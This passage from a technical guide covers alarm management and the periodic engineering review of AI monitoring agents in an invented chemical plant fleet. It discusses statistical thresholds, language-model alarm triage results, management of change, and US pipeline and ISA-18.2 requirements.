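Many machines behave differently when they start, run at full load or stand idle, so a single threshold is likely to be too low for some states and too high for others. The control system can avoid this by choosing the threshold to match the machine's current state.

In the invented plant, the vibration alert threshold for each pump is 12 millimetres per second for the first 30 seconds after its motor starts, and 7 after that. The higher threshold removes most start-up alerts without affecting detection during normal running, but a damaged bearing that vibrates at 10 only during start-up will go unnoticed.

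A wrong state signal is a bigger danger, because if it always shows a pump as starting, the looser limit applies indefinitely. Before the Milford Haven explosion, the control system showed a shut valve as open, so engineers have good reason not to trust a single signal. The invented plant determines the state from the measured motor current and restores the normal limit after 30 seconds, even if the pump still appears to be starting.

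### Agreement between sensors

Two sensors seldom fail in the same way at the same moment, so a system can require them to agree. If each sensor gives a false signal in 1% of healthy cases, detects 90% of faults and errs independently of the others, the results are:

| Rule for raising an alert | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 90% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 81% |
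| Either of two sensors | 2% | 99% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 97% |

The two-of-three rule reduces false alerts and improves detection, but the plant has to buy and maintain three sensors. The benefit shrinks if the sensors share a power supply or a damp cabinet, because they can fail together.

Requiring sensors to agree before raising an alert misses faults that only one of them can detect, such as a small gas leak right beside that sensor. It can also delay alerts, because different kinds of sensor may react at different times. If a bearing starts to vibrate a week before it heats up, an alert that needs both signs comes a week later than one that needs only vibration.

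### Grouping and temporary suppression

One fault can set off many accurate alarms. In *OperAItor*, a worsening condition may first raise an alarm, then activate an interlock and finally stop the plant, so the right response depends on the underlying condition rather than on each alarm separately. Grouping combines related alerts into one message, which leaves people less to read but doesn't make any alert more accurate.

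If the shared cooling-water pump in the hypothetical plant trips, the operator gets one message that names the pump and lists the five affected reactors. The operator could then miss a separate fault, such as a stuck valve on reactor 3, because it looks like part of the same problem. A reactor therefore gets its own alarm if it heats up faster than the others or stays hot after the pump restarts.

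Operators can also shelve an alert, or silence it temporarily. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a control system at a US physics laboratory that combines deadbands, delays and shelving. The system notifies people of critical alarms at any hour but holds notifications of non-critical ones until business hours.

Shelving needs a time limit because people forget to end it. If an operator silences the alert on a worn pump until its repair on Thursday and nobody turns it back on, the new bearing has no alarm. In the invented plant, an operator can shelve one alert on one machine until the end of the shift at the latest, and the shelved alert appears in the written handover. Nobody can shelve a reactor alarm. While the pump's alert is shelved, a second alert at 9 millimetres per second stays active in case the pump gets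 worse.

Software can automatically learn which alerts to suppress. *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026), a design for office IT systems, gives the example of a harmless nightly job that sets off alerts until the system recognises the pattern and suppresses them. A sudden spike, a steady upward trend or a related problem elsewhere overrides the suppression. Plants would do well to copy these overrides, but automatic learning is riskier for machinery. If a real fault makes a pump shake every night, the system could learn to ignore it, so an engineer should approve any permanent suppression rule.

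### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Engineers can choose a false-alert rate and calculate the threshold from healthy data, instead of choosing the threshold directly. They could use past readings to find a limit that healthy readings exceed once in 10,000, but they would need well over 10,000 readings. One machine in the invented fleet takes 69 days to produce 10,000.

Extreme value theory needs less data because it extrapolates from the highest readings. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) compares its basis to the central limit theorem, but for extremes instead of averages: the highest values from many different distributions follow the same family of curves. In the usual version, called peaks-over-threshold, engineers choose a preliminary limit *u* that few healthy readings exceed. They fit a curve to the amounts by which those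 readings exceed it, then extend the curve to the rate they want:

*threshold = u + (σ ÷ ξ) × ((share of readings above u ÷ target rate)^ξ − 1)*

The fitted value *σ* describes how widely the excesses spread, and *ξ* describes how heavy the tail is, meaning how common very large values are. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *u + σ × ln(share above u ÷ target rate)*.

Suppose 2% of a healthy pump's readings exceed 5 millimetres per second, *σ* is 0.4 and the target false-alert rate is 0.01% of readings. The threshold is 7.1 millimetres per second if *ξ* is zero but 8.8 if it is 0.2. If the engineers used 7.1 when the true *ξ* was 0.2, they would get about five times as many false alerts as they intended.

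The method assumes that readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, as *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) states. Some versions recalculate the threshold as the data change. The system in *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), which monitors mobile networks, does so continuously. But a threshold that adjusts to the data can also adjust to a slowly growing fault, which then never triggers an alert.

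*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) limits each change to the threshold to 5%. The threshold can still rise too far, but more slowly, since fourteen increases of 5% nearly double it. The paper fits the curve to the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 scores in that group, which means 1,500 scores in total. One machine in the fleet would need about ten days to produce that many.

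Conformal methods make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They compare each new score with a set of scores from healthy machines:

*p-value = (1 + healthy scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (1 + all healthy scores)*

If a new score is higher than all 999 healthy scores, its p-value is 1 in 1,000. An agent that raises an alert whenever the p-value is 1% or less will raise false alerts on at most 1% of healthy cases on average. This holds only if the new healthy scores are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Warmer weather or a worn sensor would break exchangeability. A 1% rate would mean 720 false alerts a day in the fleet. A target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 healthy scores.

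Online control of the false discovery rate limits the expected share of alerts that are false. A limit of 50% means an average precision of at least 50%. Under many such rules, each check uses up some of an allowance for errors, and each alert restores some. After months without a fault, the allowance may be so small that the agent misses the next one. The original rules also had trouble with correlated readings. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) presents new rules designed to overcome both problems and supports them with theory and experiments.

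| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value theory | Approximately the chosen false-positive rate | Independent readings, an unchanging distribution and a good fit to the tail |
| Conformal methods | At most the chosen false-positive rate, on average | New healthy scores are exchangeable with the old ones |
| Online false-discovery control | At most the chosen share of false alerts, on average | Valid p-values; many rules also need independent readings |

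None of these methods guarantees that the agent will detect faults. A guaranteed precision may not suit the plant, because it can cost more than it saves if technicians respond to every alert, as with the maintenance manager's 50% rule.

### Language models that triage alarms

A language model can read a sensor summary, a manual and old maintenance notes together, so it could sort alerts by urgency and dismiss those that look false. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of informative alarms from existing condition-monitoring systems below 20%. The agent it describes searches analysts' notes and work orders for similar past cases. An experienced analyst helped evaluate the agent, and the paper calls the results promising but preliminary.

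The most useful independent test is *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026). Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, 25 of which were healthy. Each model first worked from a summary of the plant's measurements, then also received the diagnosis of a conventional statistical model, the "specialist".

| | Correct diagnoses | Healthy runs diagnosed as faulty |
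|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% | 4.6% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% | 56.0% |
| Language model with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% | 9.7% |

Putting a language model above the specialist removed most of the false alarms but made the diagnoses less accurate overall. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model was initially wrong, and in 140 of them the language model's final answer was still wrong. In some of these 140 cases, the language model may have named the wrong fault instead of dismissing a fault altogether. Kim deliberately chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to study, so its 56% false-alarm rate may not be typical.

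Telling the models not to defer automatically to either source made them copy fewer of the specialist's mistakes but also ignore more of its correct diagnoses.

Kim also tested the models alone on three sets of bearing recordings. They classified faulty bearings as healthy in 11%, 19% and 48% of cases. When Kim added information about the vibration that specific faults cause, these figures fell to 7%, 0.2% and 0.6%. On the third set, however, the share of healthy bearings classified as faulty rose from 26% to 88%, so the added information had much the same effect there as lowering an alert threshold.

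*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested triage on a larger set of 1,247 computer security alerts, though the developers of the best system ran the test themselves. The best overall of five existing approaches dismissed 40.4% of the real attacks. The paper's own system, which follows a set protocol for investigating each alert, dismissed only 3.1% (seven attacks) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It still missed all three alerts of one type. The same seven mistakes look less serious as a share of all the alerts it dismissed, 99.3% of which were harmless.

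The value of triage depends mostly on that miss rate. Suppose a language model dismisses 90% of the invented fleet's 50.4 weekly false alerts, which saves about $91,000 in inspections. Catching the 1.8 real faults among each week's alerts is worth about $356,000, so triage pays only if the model dismisses less than about 25% of those faults. The plant would gain about $80,000 a week with a miss rate of 3.1% and lose about $53,000 with one of 40.4%.

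Vendors' figures can omit the number of real faults a product dismissed, as Emerson's alarm count did, so a buyer should ask for that number and who ran the test. In the invented plant, a language model may sort the engineer's queue and explain each alert, but it may not delete any. Engineers later compare the lowest-ranked alerts with actual breakdowns.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of false alerts | Typical sign | Remedy to try first | What the remedy may delay or hide |
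|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Brief, scattered crossings | A deadband for chattering; a short timer or average for spikes | Weak faults and short, real surges |
| Sensor fault | Sudden jumps, a flat signal or disagreement with other sensors | Repair or replace the sensor | Faults during the repair, unless there is another reading |
| Start-up | Alerts soon after a machine starts | A separate threshold for start-up | Faults that appear only during start-up |
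| Wrong limit | Steady alerts from machines that inspections find healthy | Recalculate the limit from healthy data and costs | Weak faults, if the new limit is higher |
| Drift | Alerts that gradually become more frequent | Find out what changed, then recalibrate the sensor or retrain the model | A slowly growing fault that engineers mistake for drift |

When a sensor's readings no longer reflect the machine, repairing the sensor is better than adding any filter. Suppose a loose sensor cable on the cooling pump causes false spikes, and an engineer adds a delay timer that removes them all. The false-alert record now looks excellent, but the cable is still loose. When it breaks, the signal goes flat, and the agent raises no alert as the pump's bearing wears out.

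If a sensor keeps causing alerts on a sound machine, gives a different reading from a handheld instrument, or shows jumps faster than the machine could physically produce, technicians should check it before anyone changes a setting. The analysts Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed particularly wanted fewer false alarms from cable and sensor faults. At $2,000 per needless inspection, a new $300 cable would pay for itself the first time it prevented one.

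A plant can also use software to detect failing sensors, and should test it as strictly as any other detector. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) measures how long such software takes to detect a broken sensor and how many false alarms it raises at a fixed miss rate. An alarm raised before the sensor fails counts as false, so that chance alarms are not counted as detections.

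## The periodic engineering review, step by step

A periodic engineering review is a scheduled check of an agent's thresholds, false alerts and missed faults. Engineers compare the agent's alerts with what happened to the machines, because a lack of alerts does not show that the machines are healthy.

In the invented fleet of 500 machines, engineers review the monitoring agent every 13 weeks, in nine steps:

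| Step | Input | Output | Responsible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather the records | Alerts, scores, work orders, breakdowns, sensor faults, changes to settings | One dated history for each machine | Reliability engineer |
| 2. Label the alerts | The histories, technicians' notes and photographs | Each alert marked true, false, nuisance or unresolved | Reliability engineer; a second one decides doubtful cases |
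| 3. Look for missed faults | Breakdowns, extra inspections, test faults | A list of faults that had no timely alert | Reliability engineer and technicians |
| 4. Estimate the rates | Labels and missed faults | Precision and detection rate, with intervals | Second reliability engineer |
| 5. Find the worst machines | False alerts per machine | A short list, with a cause for each machine | Reliability engineer and technicians |
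| 6. Propose changes | Causes and costs | Repairs, new settings, or a decision to change nothing | Reliability engineer |
| 7. Replay the changes | Stored scores and labels | False alerts removed and true alerts lost | Reliability engineer |
| 8. Approve the changes | A completed change form | A signed approval or refusal | Maintenance manager and second reliability engineer |
| 9. Check the effect | Settings in the live system, next quarter's records | Confirmation, or a return to the old setting | Control engineer for the settings; second reliability engineer for the results |

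### Gathering the records and labelling the alerts

The records must include the model version and the threshold in use on each date. Without them, engineers might blame the current threshold for alerts that an old one produced.

In the invented quarter, the agent sends 1,000 messages, which the engineers label as follows:

| Label | Meaning | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| True | A technician found the fault in time to repair it | 23 |
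| False | A technician found a sound machine | 645 |
| Nuisance | The message was accurate but needed no action | 320 |
| Unresolved | The evidence is too weak to decide | 12 |

Without the nuisance messages, 680 alerts remain.

Whether an alarm is labeled false can depend on what the controller knew at the time. According to PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), a pipeline alarm is false if it does not accurately reflect the condition, or if it can mislead the controller into believing in a condition that does not exist. An alarm set off by a maintenance test is therefore false if nobody told the controller about the test.

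Engineers also need a rule for matching alerts to faults. If they count any alert in the 30 days before a breakdown as a warning, then on a machine with a loose sensor cable that sets off alerts nearly every day, every breakdown will seem to have been predicted. In the invented fleet, an alert counts as true only if it points to the part that was failing, so a bearing alert is not a warning of a burnt-out motor winding.

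The 12 unresolved alerts stay on the list until the next review, when the engineers check whether any of the machines that triggered them have broken down. Dropping these alerts would make the results look more certain than they are.

### When a repair removes the evidence

If a technician replaces a bearing after an alert and throws the old one away, an engineer may label the alert true because the work order says "bearing replaced", even though the old bearing could have been sound. The machine running well afterward doesn't show that the alert was true, because it would also have run well with the old bearing if that bearing was sound.

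Engineers can also mistake a real alert for a false one. If a technician tightens a loose bolt during an inspection, finds nothing else wrong and writes "no fault found", the engineer will probably label the alert false, even though the loose bolt caused it.

If 10 of the quarter's 23 true labels rested only on the words "bearing replaced", as few as 13 of the alerts might reflect real faults, and precision could be as low as 1.9% instead of 3.4%. A larger sample would not correct this error, because the same habit would affect every label.

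Technicians can preserve the evidence by measuring vibration before they touch anything, photographing the removed part, and keeping it until the review. In the invented fleet, a workshop also cuts open five removed bearings each quarter. This costs little compared with a wrong decision about the threshold.

Inspection results are biased because technicians mostly check machines with alerts, so most of the faults they find are ones the agent has already detected. An agent could appear to detect nearly every fault because nobody looks for the faults it misses.

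### Looking for missed faults

It seems natural to pick some moments when the agent was silent and check whether the machine was really healthy. This works badly when faults are rare. If engineers check 300 random samples and find no faults, the true share of faulty samples could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of finding none. A useful shortcut for this upper limit is:

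*highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of samples with no faults*

The fleet produces about 6.55 million scores in a quarter, and 1% of those is about 65,500. Three missed faults lasting five days each would account for 2,160 scores, or about one in 3,000. The engineers would need about 9,100 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those scores. At $2,000 per inspection, the first 300 checks would cost $600,000.

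Four other methods find missed faults with less work.

**Failure records** are the best place to start. Engineers list every breakdown and urgent repair, then check whether a timely alert came before each one. In the invented quarter, two machines broke down without warning. These records are easy to collect, but they leave out faults that have not yet caused a breakdown and faulty parts that technicians happened to replace during scheduled maintenance. Operators' reports can fill some of the gaps. PHMSA's *Control Room Management, Inspection Form* (2012) includes a check for a formal process for controllers to report alarm problems, and notes that alarm logs may not list every alarm that failed to function when required.

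**Samples just below the threshold** are much more likely to contain faults than random ones. The engineers inspect the 40 machines with the highest scores below the threshold and find one worn bearing. The inspections cost $80,000, and catching the fault saves $198,000. The 2.5% fault rate is above the 1% at which an inspection pays for itself, so the threshold may be slightly too high. But the evidence is weak, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 13%. This method also misses any fault that the model scores very low.

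**Injected test faults** can reveal such blind spots. Engineers add the vibration pattern of a known fault to a copy of a healthy machine's data and see whether the agent raises an alert. They could also fit a worn bearing to a test machine. If the agent detects 91 of 100 injected faults, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 84% to 95%. That interval applies only to faults that resemble the injected ones, and real faults are often messier.

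Pooling data from similar machines gives engineers more real faults to review. If four sites with the same machines and agent each have 26 faults a quarter, together they have 104. But a good average can hide a bad site. If the agent detects 92 of the 104 faults, it may have detected 23 at each site, or all 26 at three sites and only 14 at the fourth. Engineers should compare the sites before combining their data.

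### How much one quarter can show

The engineers now know of 26 faults. The agent detected 23, two caused breakdowns, and one turned up in the inspections just below the threshold. The precision is 23 ÷ 680, or 3.4%, and the detection rate is 23 ÷ 26, or 88%.

Both figures would vary from quarter to quarter even if the agent stayed exactly the same. A 95% interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. The method that produces it captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a share *p* of *n* cases, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it works reasonably well with small numbers:

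*interval = (p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)*

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The results are:

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 23 of 680 | 3.4% | 2.3% to 5.0% |
| Detection rate, one quarter | 23 of 26 | 88% | 71% to 96% |
| Detection rate, if the next three quarters are the same | 92 of 104 | 88% | 81% to 93% |

One quarter's data is enough to show that most alerts are false, but not whether the agent detects faults well. Missed faults would cost the fleet about $200,000 a quarter at a detection rate of 96% and about $1.5 million at 71%. If the agent had detected 25 of 26 faults in the previous quarter, two more than in this one, a manager might conclude that it was getting worse, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

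The intervals account only for random variation. If all 12 unresolved alerts turned out to be true, precision would be 5.1%, just outside its interval. If four more missed faults were still undiscovered, the detection rate would be 77%. The formula also treats alerts as independent, but a few machines in this fleet raise most of the false ones, so the interval for precision is too narrow.

### The machines behind most false alerts

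Alarm engineers use the term "bad actors" for alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with these because fixing them brings a large improvement for relatively little effort. If the alarm system still misses its targets afterwards, or its configuration is poor throughout, the centre recommends a full review of every alarm.

In the invented quarter, eight of the 500 machines produce 390 of the 645 false alerts, or 60%:

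| Machines | False alerts | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three pumps | 210 | Loose sensor cables |
| Four compressors | 140 | High vibration just after starting, several times a day |
| One fan | 40 | Unknown |

A fleet-wide average would hide this pattern. Without the eight machines, precision would be about 8%, assuming that none of the true alerts came from them. Raising the threshold everywhere to reduce alerts from these eight would also make the agent less sensitive on the other 492.

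The engineers propose repairing the cables and using a higher threshold for each compressor's first score after a start. They make no changes to the fan until a technician has examined it. The maintenance manager, who is tired of false alerts, also asks them to consider a higher threshold for the whole fleet.

### Replaying the changes on past data

Before changing a setting, engineers can work out what it would have done to alerts they have already labelled. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests using the past month or year. For the fleet, a program applies each proposed setting to the stored scores and counts the alerts that would have disappeared:

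| Proposed change | False alerts removed | True alerts lost | Effect on costs in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair three cables | About 210 | Probably none | Saves about $420,000 |
| Higher threshold after starts, four compressors | 140 | 0 | Saves $280,000 |
| Higher threshold for the whole fleet | 400 | 6 | Loses $388,000 |

The savings are calculated on the assumption that every false alert leads to a $2,000 inspection. The first row is an estimate, because nobody can replay the signal that an undamaged cable would have carried.

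The fleet-wide threshold saves $800,000 in inspections, but the six missed faults cost almost $1.2 million.

The compressor change loses no true alerts in the replay, but this is weak evidence because four machines have so few faults. Having only four machines also limits the possible loss. At the fleet's average rate, they would have about 0.2 faults a quarter, so if the agent missed all of them, the loss would average about $41,000 a quarter. If these compressors failed five times as often as other machines, the loss would be about $206,000, still less than the saving.

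A replay can also make a setting look better than it is. If engineers try 50 thresholds on the same quarter's data and choose the best, they are partly choosing the one that happened to suit that quarter. It is better to choose a threshold using older quarters and then test it once on the latest.

Replays suit the monitoring agent because its alerts do not directly change the process. Engineers have to test changes to the cooling agent on a simulator, because a different flow would have changed the reactor's temperature and the stored readings cannot show the result.

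### Management of change for thresholds

Changing a threshold takes a few seconds, so it is easy to do without telling anyone. Fitzpatrick's *Alarm management life cycle* describes how this could hide a danger. A monitor for hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, keeps sounding, and someone raises its set-point (its alert threshold) because the alarms seem like a nuisance. In fact, gas escapes each time workers take a sample. An audit that compares the monitor with the approved set-point would find the change, and with it the faulty sampling procedure.

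US employers already have to control many changes of this kind. As Hansen and Gammel (2008) explain, the federal standard for hazardous chemical processes requires written procedures for changes to technology, equipment and procedures, except when a company replaces something with its equivalent. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, includes revisions to computer programs and changes in alarms and interlocks in its guidance on the standard. It also lists what a typical change form may contain. For the invented compressors, the main entries might be:

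| Entry | The compressor threshold |
|---|---|
| Description and purpose | Use a higher threshold for the first score after each start, to reduce false alerts |
| Technical basis | The replay removed 140 false alerts and no true ones |
| Safety considerations | The agent may miss a fault that appears only during starts, so a technician measures each compressor during one start a month |
| Procedures and training | Update the list of thresholds and tell every shift before the change |
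| Duration | 13 weeks, after which the old threshold returns unless the next review confirms the new one |
| Approval | Maintenance manager and second reliability engineer |

The time limit matters because, according to OSHA, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody controls them. PHMSA's inspection form treats the return to normal as a change that needs the same procedure. Without that procedure, an operator who is used to the temporary threshold may not know that the old one is back.

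Requiring a full hazard study for every small adjustment would encourage people to avoid the procedure. OSHA says that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex or significant one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from operations, maintenance and safety. Fitzpatrick notes that such fast-track procedures are common, but warns that an alarm system can hardly keep its integrity if people make changes outside the formal process.

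In the invented plant, engineers can use the checklist to change an alert's threshold on up to ten machines if the alert goes only to their own queue. Any change to a reactor alarm's threshold needs the full procedure, because raising it gives the operator less warning time and lowering it could cause extra alarms that crowd out others.

Operators may also want to adjust thresholds themselves. For pipelines, PHMSA says controllers should not be able to change the alarms that mark critical maximum and minimum values, but can adjust the operational alarms that warn them earlier. The same division would suit an agent's alerts in other industries.

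### Checking the effect

After the change, the control engineer reads the threshold from the live system. PHMSA's inspection form includes this check because a list of approved set-points shows only what the values should be. Someone may have typed 0.85 instead of 0.58, or a software update may have restored the old value.

The second reliability engineer compares the next quarter with the last one:

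| Machines | Change | False alerts before | False alerts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pumps | New cables | 210 | 5 |
| Four compressors | Higher threshold after starts | 140 | 12 |
| One fan | None | 40 | 15 |

The fan improved although nobody touched it. The engineers had picked it because it had an unusually bad quarter, and such quarters are often followed by more normal ones. This may also explain part of the improvement in the other seven machines, though it can hardly account for a fall from 210 to 5. Comparing the changed machines with similar unchanged ones helps separate the effect of the changes from this natural recovery.

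Engineers should also check whether the changed machines had any faults and whether the agent detected them. PHMSA's inspectors accept that a more effective alarm system may not have fewer alarms. They also expect a written result when the review finds that no change is needed. This is sensible, because a team that feels obliged to change something every quarter will often be reacting to chance.

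Reviewers list the problems that remain. PHMSA expects pipeline companies to record each deficiency, the date they found it, the planned correction, the completion date or schedule, and the reason for its priority. It also expects them to look for common causes. For example, one bad batch of connectors might explain three loose cables in the same quarter.

### What US pipeline companies must check, and when

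The alarm paragraph of the US pipeline rule, 49 CFR 195.446(e), turns parts of this review into legal duties. It applies to companies whose controllers use a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects pipeline data and displays them in the control room. eCFR gives these intervals:

| When | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| At least once each calendar month | Identify points affecting safety that generated false alarms, had their alarms inhibited or were "off scan" (the system had stopped reading them), and those that had forced or manual values for longer than the work required |
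| At least once each calendar year, at most 15 months apart | Verify safety-related alarm set-points and descriptions; review the effectiveness of the alarm management plan; monitor the controllers' workload |
| When someone calibrates or changes a field instrument | Verify the associated safety-related set-points and descriptions |

The company must also correct any deficiencies these checks reveal. The 15-month limit prevents long gaps between plan reviews. Without it, a company could review its plan in January 2027 and again in December 2028, once in each calendar year but 23 months apart. The monthly duty has no such limit, so checks on 1 January and 28 February would satisfy its wording despite being 58 days apart. Checking on a fixed day each month would be better.

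PHMSA's FAQs add that an instrument's calibration is not complete until its set-points are verified, so a company cannot leave the verification for a later station visit. For the monthly check, the inspection form calls for the dates when each point was disabled and restored. These documents explain what the regulator expects, but the FAQs state that they create no new legal obligations.

The rule puts false alarms and inhibited alarms in the same monthly check, which is useful because false alarms often lead to inhibited ones. An operator may silence an alarm after it has been wrong several times. If engineers counted only false alarms, silencing it would look like an improvement.

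### Monitoring, assessment and audit in ISA-18.2

ISA-18.2, the US alarm management standard, makes review part of a lifecycle. A company first writes an alarm philosophy, which sets out its principles and procedures. The company then identifies possible alarms, rationalizes them (decides which ones it needs and records why), designs them in detail and puts them into service. The remaining stages are operation, maintenance, monitoring and assessment, management of change, and audit.

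ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report also known as TR18.2.5, distinguishes three activities that plants often run together:

| Activity | Meaning in TR18.2.5 | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measuring and reporting quantitative performance, in some cases continuously | Software counts alerts and checks each sensor every day |
| Assessment | Comparing those measurements, and more subjective information, with goals and performance metrics | Engineers carry out the nine-step review |
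| Audit | A comprehensive assessment that also covers working practices, such as management of change | Someone from another site checks each year whether people follow the procedure |

An audit can find problems that monitoring and assessment miss. Suppose an engineer has been raising thresholds without filling in forms, which makes the fleet's figures look excellent. Monitoring would show fewer alerts, and an assessor might approve of the result. An auditor who compared the live thresholds with the signed forms would discover the changes.

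The standard also connects these activities in three loops. If monitoring reveals a loose cable, maintenance fixes it and the alarm returns to monitoring. If monitoring reveals a poor threshold, the problem goes to management of change. If an audit finds a fault in the plant's own rules, such as letting anyone edit a threshold, the company has to revise its alarm philosophy.

According to ISA, even an alarm system that follows good design practice may perform poorly when it first goes into service. One that performs well may deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, or if nobody enforces the procedure for changes. Fitzpatrick similarly describes an initial improvement followed by gradual erosion. An AI agent has the same weaknesses, and its model can also become outdated even if every sensor still works.

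### Which rules bind an AI agent

Whether these documents apply to an agent depends on what it monitors and who receives its alerts, more than on whether it uses AI:

| Document | Legal force | When it covers an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 49 CFR 195.446(e) | Binding on US hazardous-liquid pipelines with a SCADA control room | When the agent's safety-related alarms go to a controller |
| 49 CFR 195.444(c) | Binding on software that detects leaks in those pipelines | When the agent looks for signs of a leak |
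| US process safety standard | Binding on processes with highly hazardous chemicals | Probably when a change to the agent affects such a process |
| ISA-18.2 and TR18.2.5 | A voluntary standard and its guidance, unless a law or contract requires them | A model for any agent; written for alarms that need an operator's timely response |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transportation of Hazardous Liquids by Pipeline* defines computational pipeline monitoring as a software-based tool that alerts the dispatcher to a possible anomaly that may indicate a release, a definition broad enough to include AI leak detection. The current regulations require these systems to follow API RP 1130, an American Petroleum Institute standard, in their operation, maintenance, testing, record keeping and dispatcher training. The requirement long predates today's AI agents, since the Research and Special Programs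 Administration's *Pipeline Safety* (1998) made an earlier version of the standard compulsory for software-based leak detection.

A company cannot avoid the alarm rule by calling an alarm something else. In its inspection form, PHMSA recognises that companies may use words such as "alert", and it requires software-calculated alarms to be accurate too. But an agent that reports a pump's efficiency to a maintenance engineer is probably outside the rule. PHMSA does not generally regard equipment efficiency alarms as safety-related, and maintenance staff who only watch a pipeline's status would not normally be controllers.

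The pipeline rules also exclude refining and manufacturing facilities, so they do not apply to the invented chemical plant. The process safety standard might apply, depending on the plant's chemicals. The plant follows the pipeline intervals voluntarily because they are a reasonable model for alarms that protect people.

Pipeline companies should check the text again in January 2027. According to the law firm VNF, PHMSA issued direct final rules in 2026 to adopt newer editions of several industry standards. Each rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless PHMSA received an adverse comment.

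### How often to review each tier

Reviewing an agent too often wastes money, and reviewing it too seldom lets problems last longer. If a review costs *R*, the agent deteriorates *λ* times a week on average (a small fraction), and each week of unnoticed deterioration costs *c*, then the average weekly cost with an interval of *T* weeks is:

*cost per week = R ÷ T + λ × c × T ÷ 2*

The division by two reflects the average delay of half an interval before the next review. The cost is lowest when:

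*T = √(2R ÷ (λ × c))*

Suppose a review of the invented fleet costs $100,000, including the inspections just below the threshold, and that about once every two years something reduces the agent's detection rate from 90% to 60%. The fleet then misses 0.6 more faults a week, which costs about $119,000 a week. Under these assumptions, reviewing every 13 weeks minimizes the total cost. The interval does not need to be exact, since reviewing every 26 weeks would raise the total cost by only about a quarter.

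The formula assumes that the engineers always notice the problem when they hold a review. A fall to 60% would probably be visible after a full quarter, but if it began halfway through, they might need a second quarter to be sure. A smaller fall could take a year or more to detect, however often they met, because the fleet has only two faults a week.

The formula is suitable for financial losses. It should not set the interval for an agent whose failure could injure someone, because the answer would depend on putting a price on the injury. For those agents, the monthly check in the pipeline rule is a better starting point. ISA-18.2 also lets companies group alarms into classes with their own requirements for testing, monitoring and audit, as Fitzpatrick explains, and risk tiers can work in the same way. The invented plant uses these intervals:

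| Tier | Full review | Reason | Between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: monitoring | Every 13 weeks | Faults are rare, so a shorter period adds little evidence | Software checks the sensors daily |
| 2: advisory | Monthly | A month provides about 60 planted errors | The owner looks at any planted error that an operator approved |
| 3: bounded-control | Monthly | The agent acts without approval, and a failure can develop within minutes | An engineer examines every override and automatic suspension by the next working day |
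| 4: coordinating | Monthly | One mistake can affect several lines | A process engineer compares one day's instructions across all the lines each week |

In tier 2, the operators as a group see just enough planted errors in a month for the 5% test described earlier. The tier 3 review includes the result of the monthly shift worked without the cooling agent.

In every tier, an engineer checks the thresholds and limits in the live system at least once a year, and someone from outside the team audits the procedure. The gap between successive checks, or successive audits, may not exceed 15 months. A monitoring agent that sends safety-related alarms to an operator also gets a monthly check for false and silenced alarms, but its full review remains quarterly.

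## Changes between reviews and moves between tiers

An agent can pass its engineering review and go wrong the following week. In the invented fleet, the next review may then be almost 13 weeks away. The plant therefore needs automatic checks between reviews, and rules for when to bring a review forward or take authority away from an agent. It also needs a rule for handling proposals to give more authority to an agent that has worked well.

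### What can change

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, in which the training data no longer resemble the data the agent receives, from model drift, in which the model no longer describes the process correctly. In the invented plant, either could happen in several ways:

| Change | Possible effect | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|
| New feedstock | The column needs more steam than the advisory agent expects | The purchasing department |
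| Replaced sensor | The new sensor reads 10% higher, so a pump's scores rise although its bearing is the same | The technician who fitted it |
| Wear | Deposits build up in the reactor's cooling jacket, so the usual flow removes less heat | Probably nobody |
| Retrained model | The vibration model has learned from a pump with a slowly growing fault and treats it as normal | The engineer who retrained it |
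| Vendor's update to a language model | The agent that sorts the engineer's queue ranks the same alerts differently | The vendor |

In most of these cases, someone knows about the change before it could show up in any statistic, so the easiest check is to require that person to tell the agent's owner. In the hypothetical plant, a technician cannot close the work order for a replaced sensor until the owner has been told.

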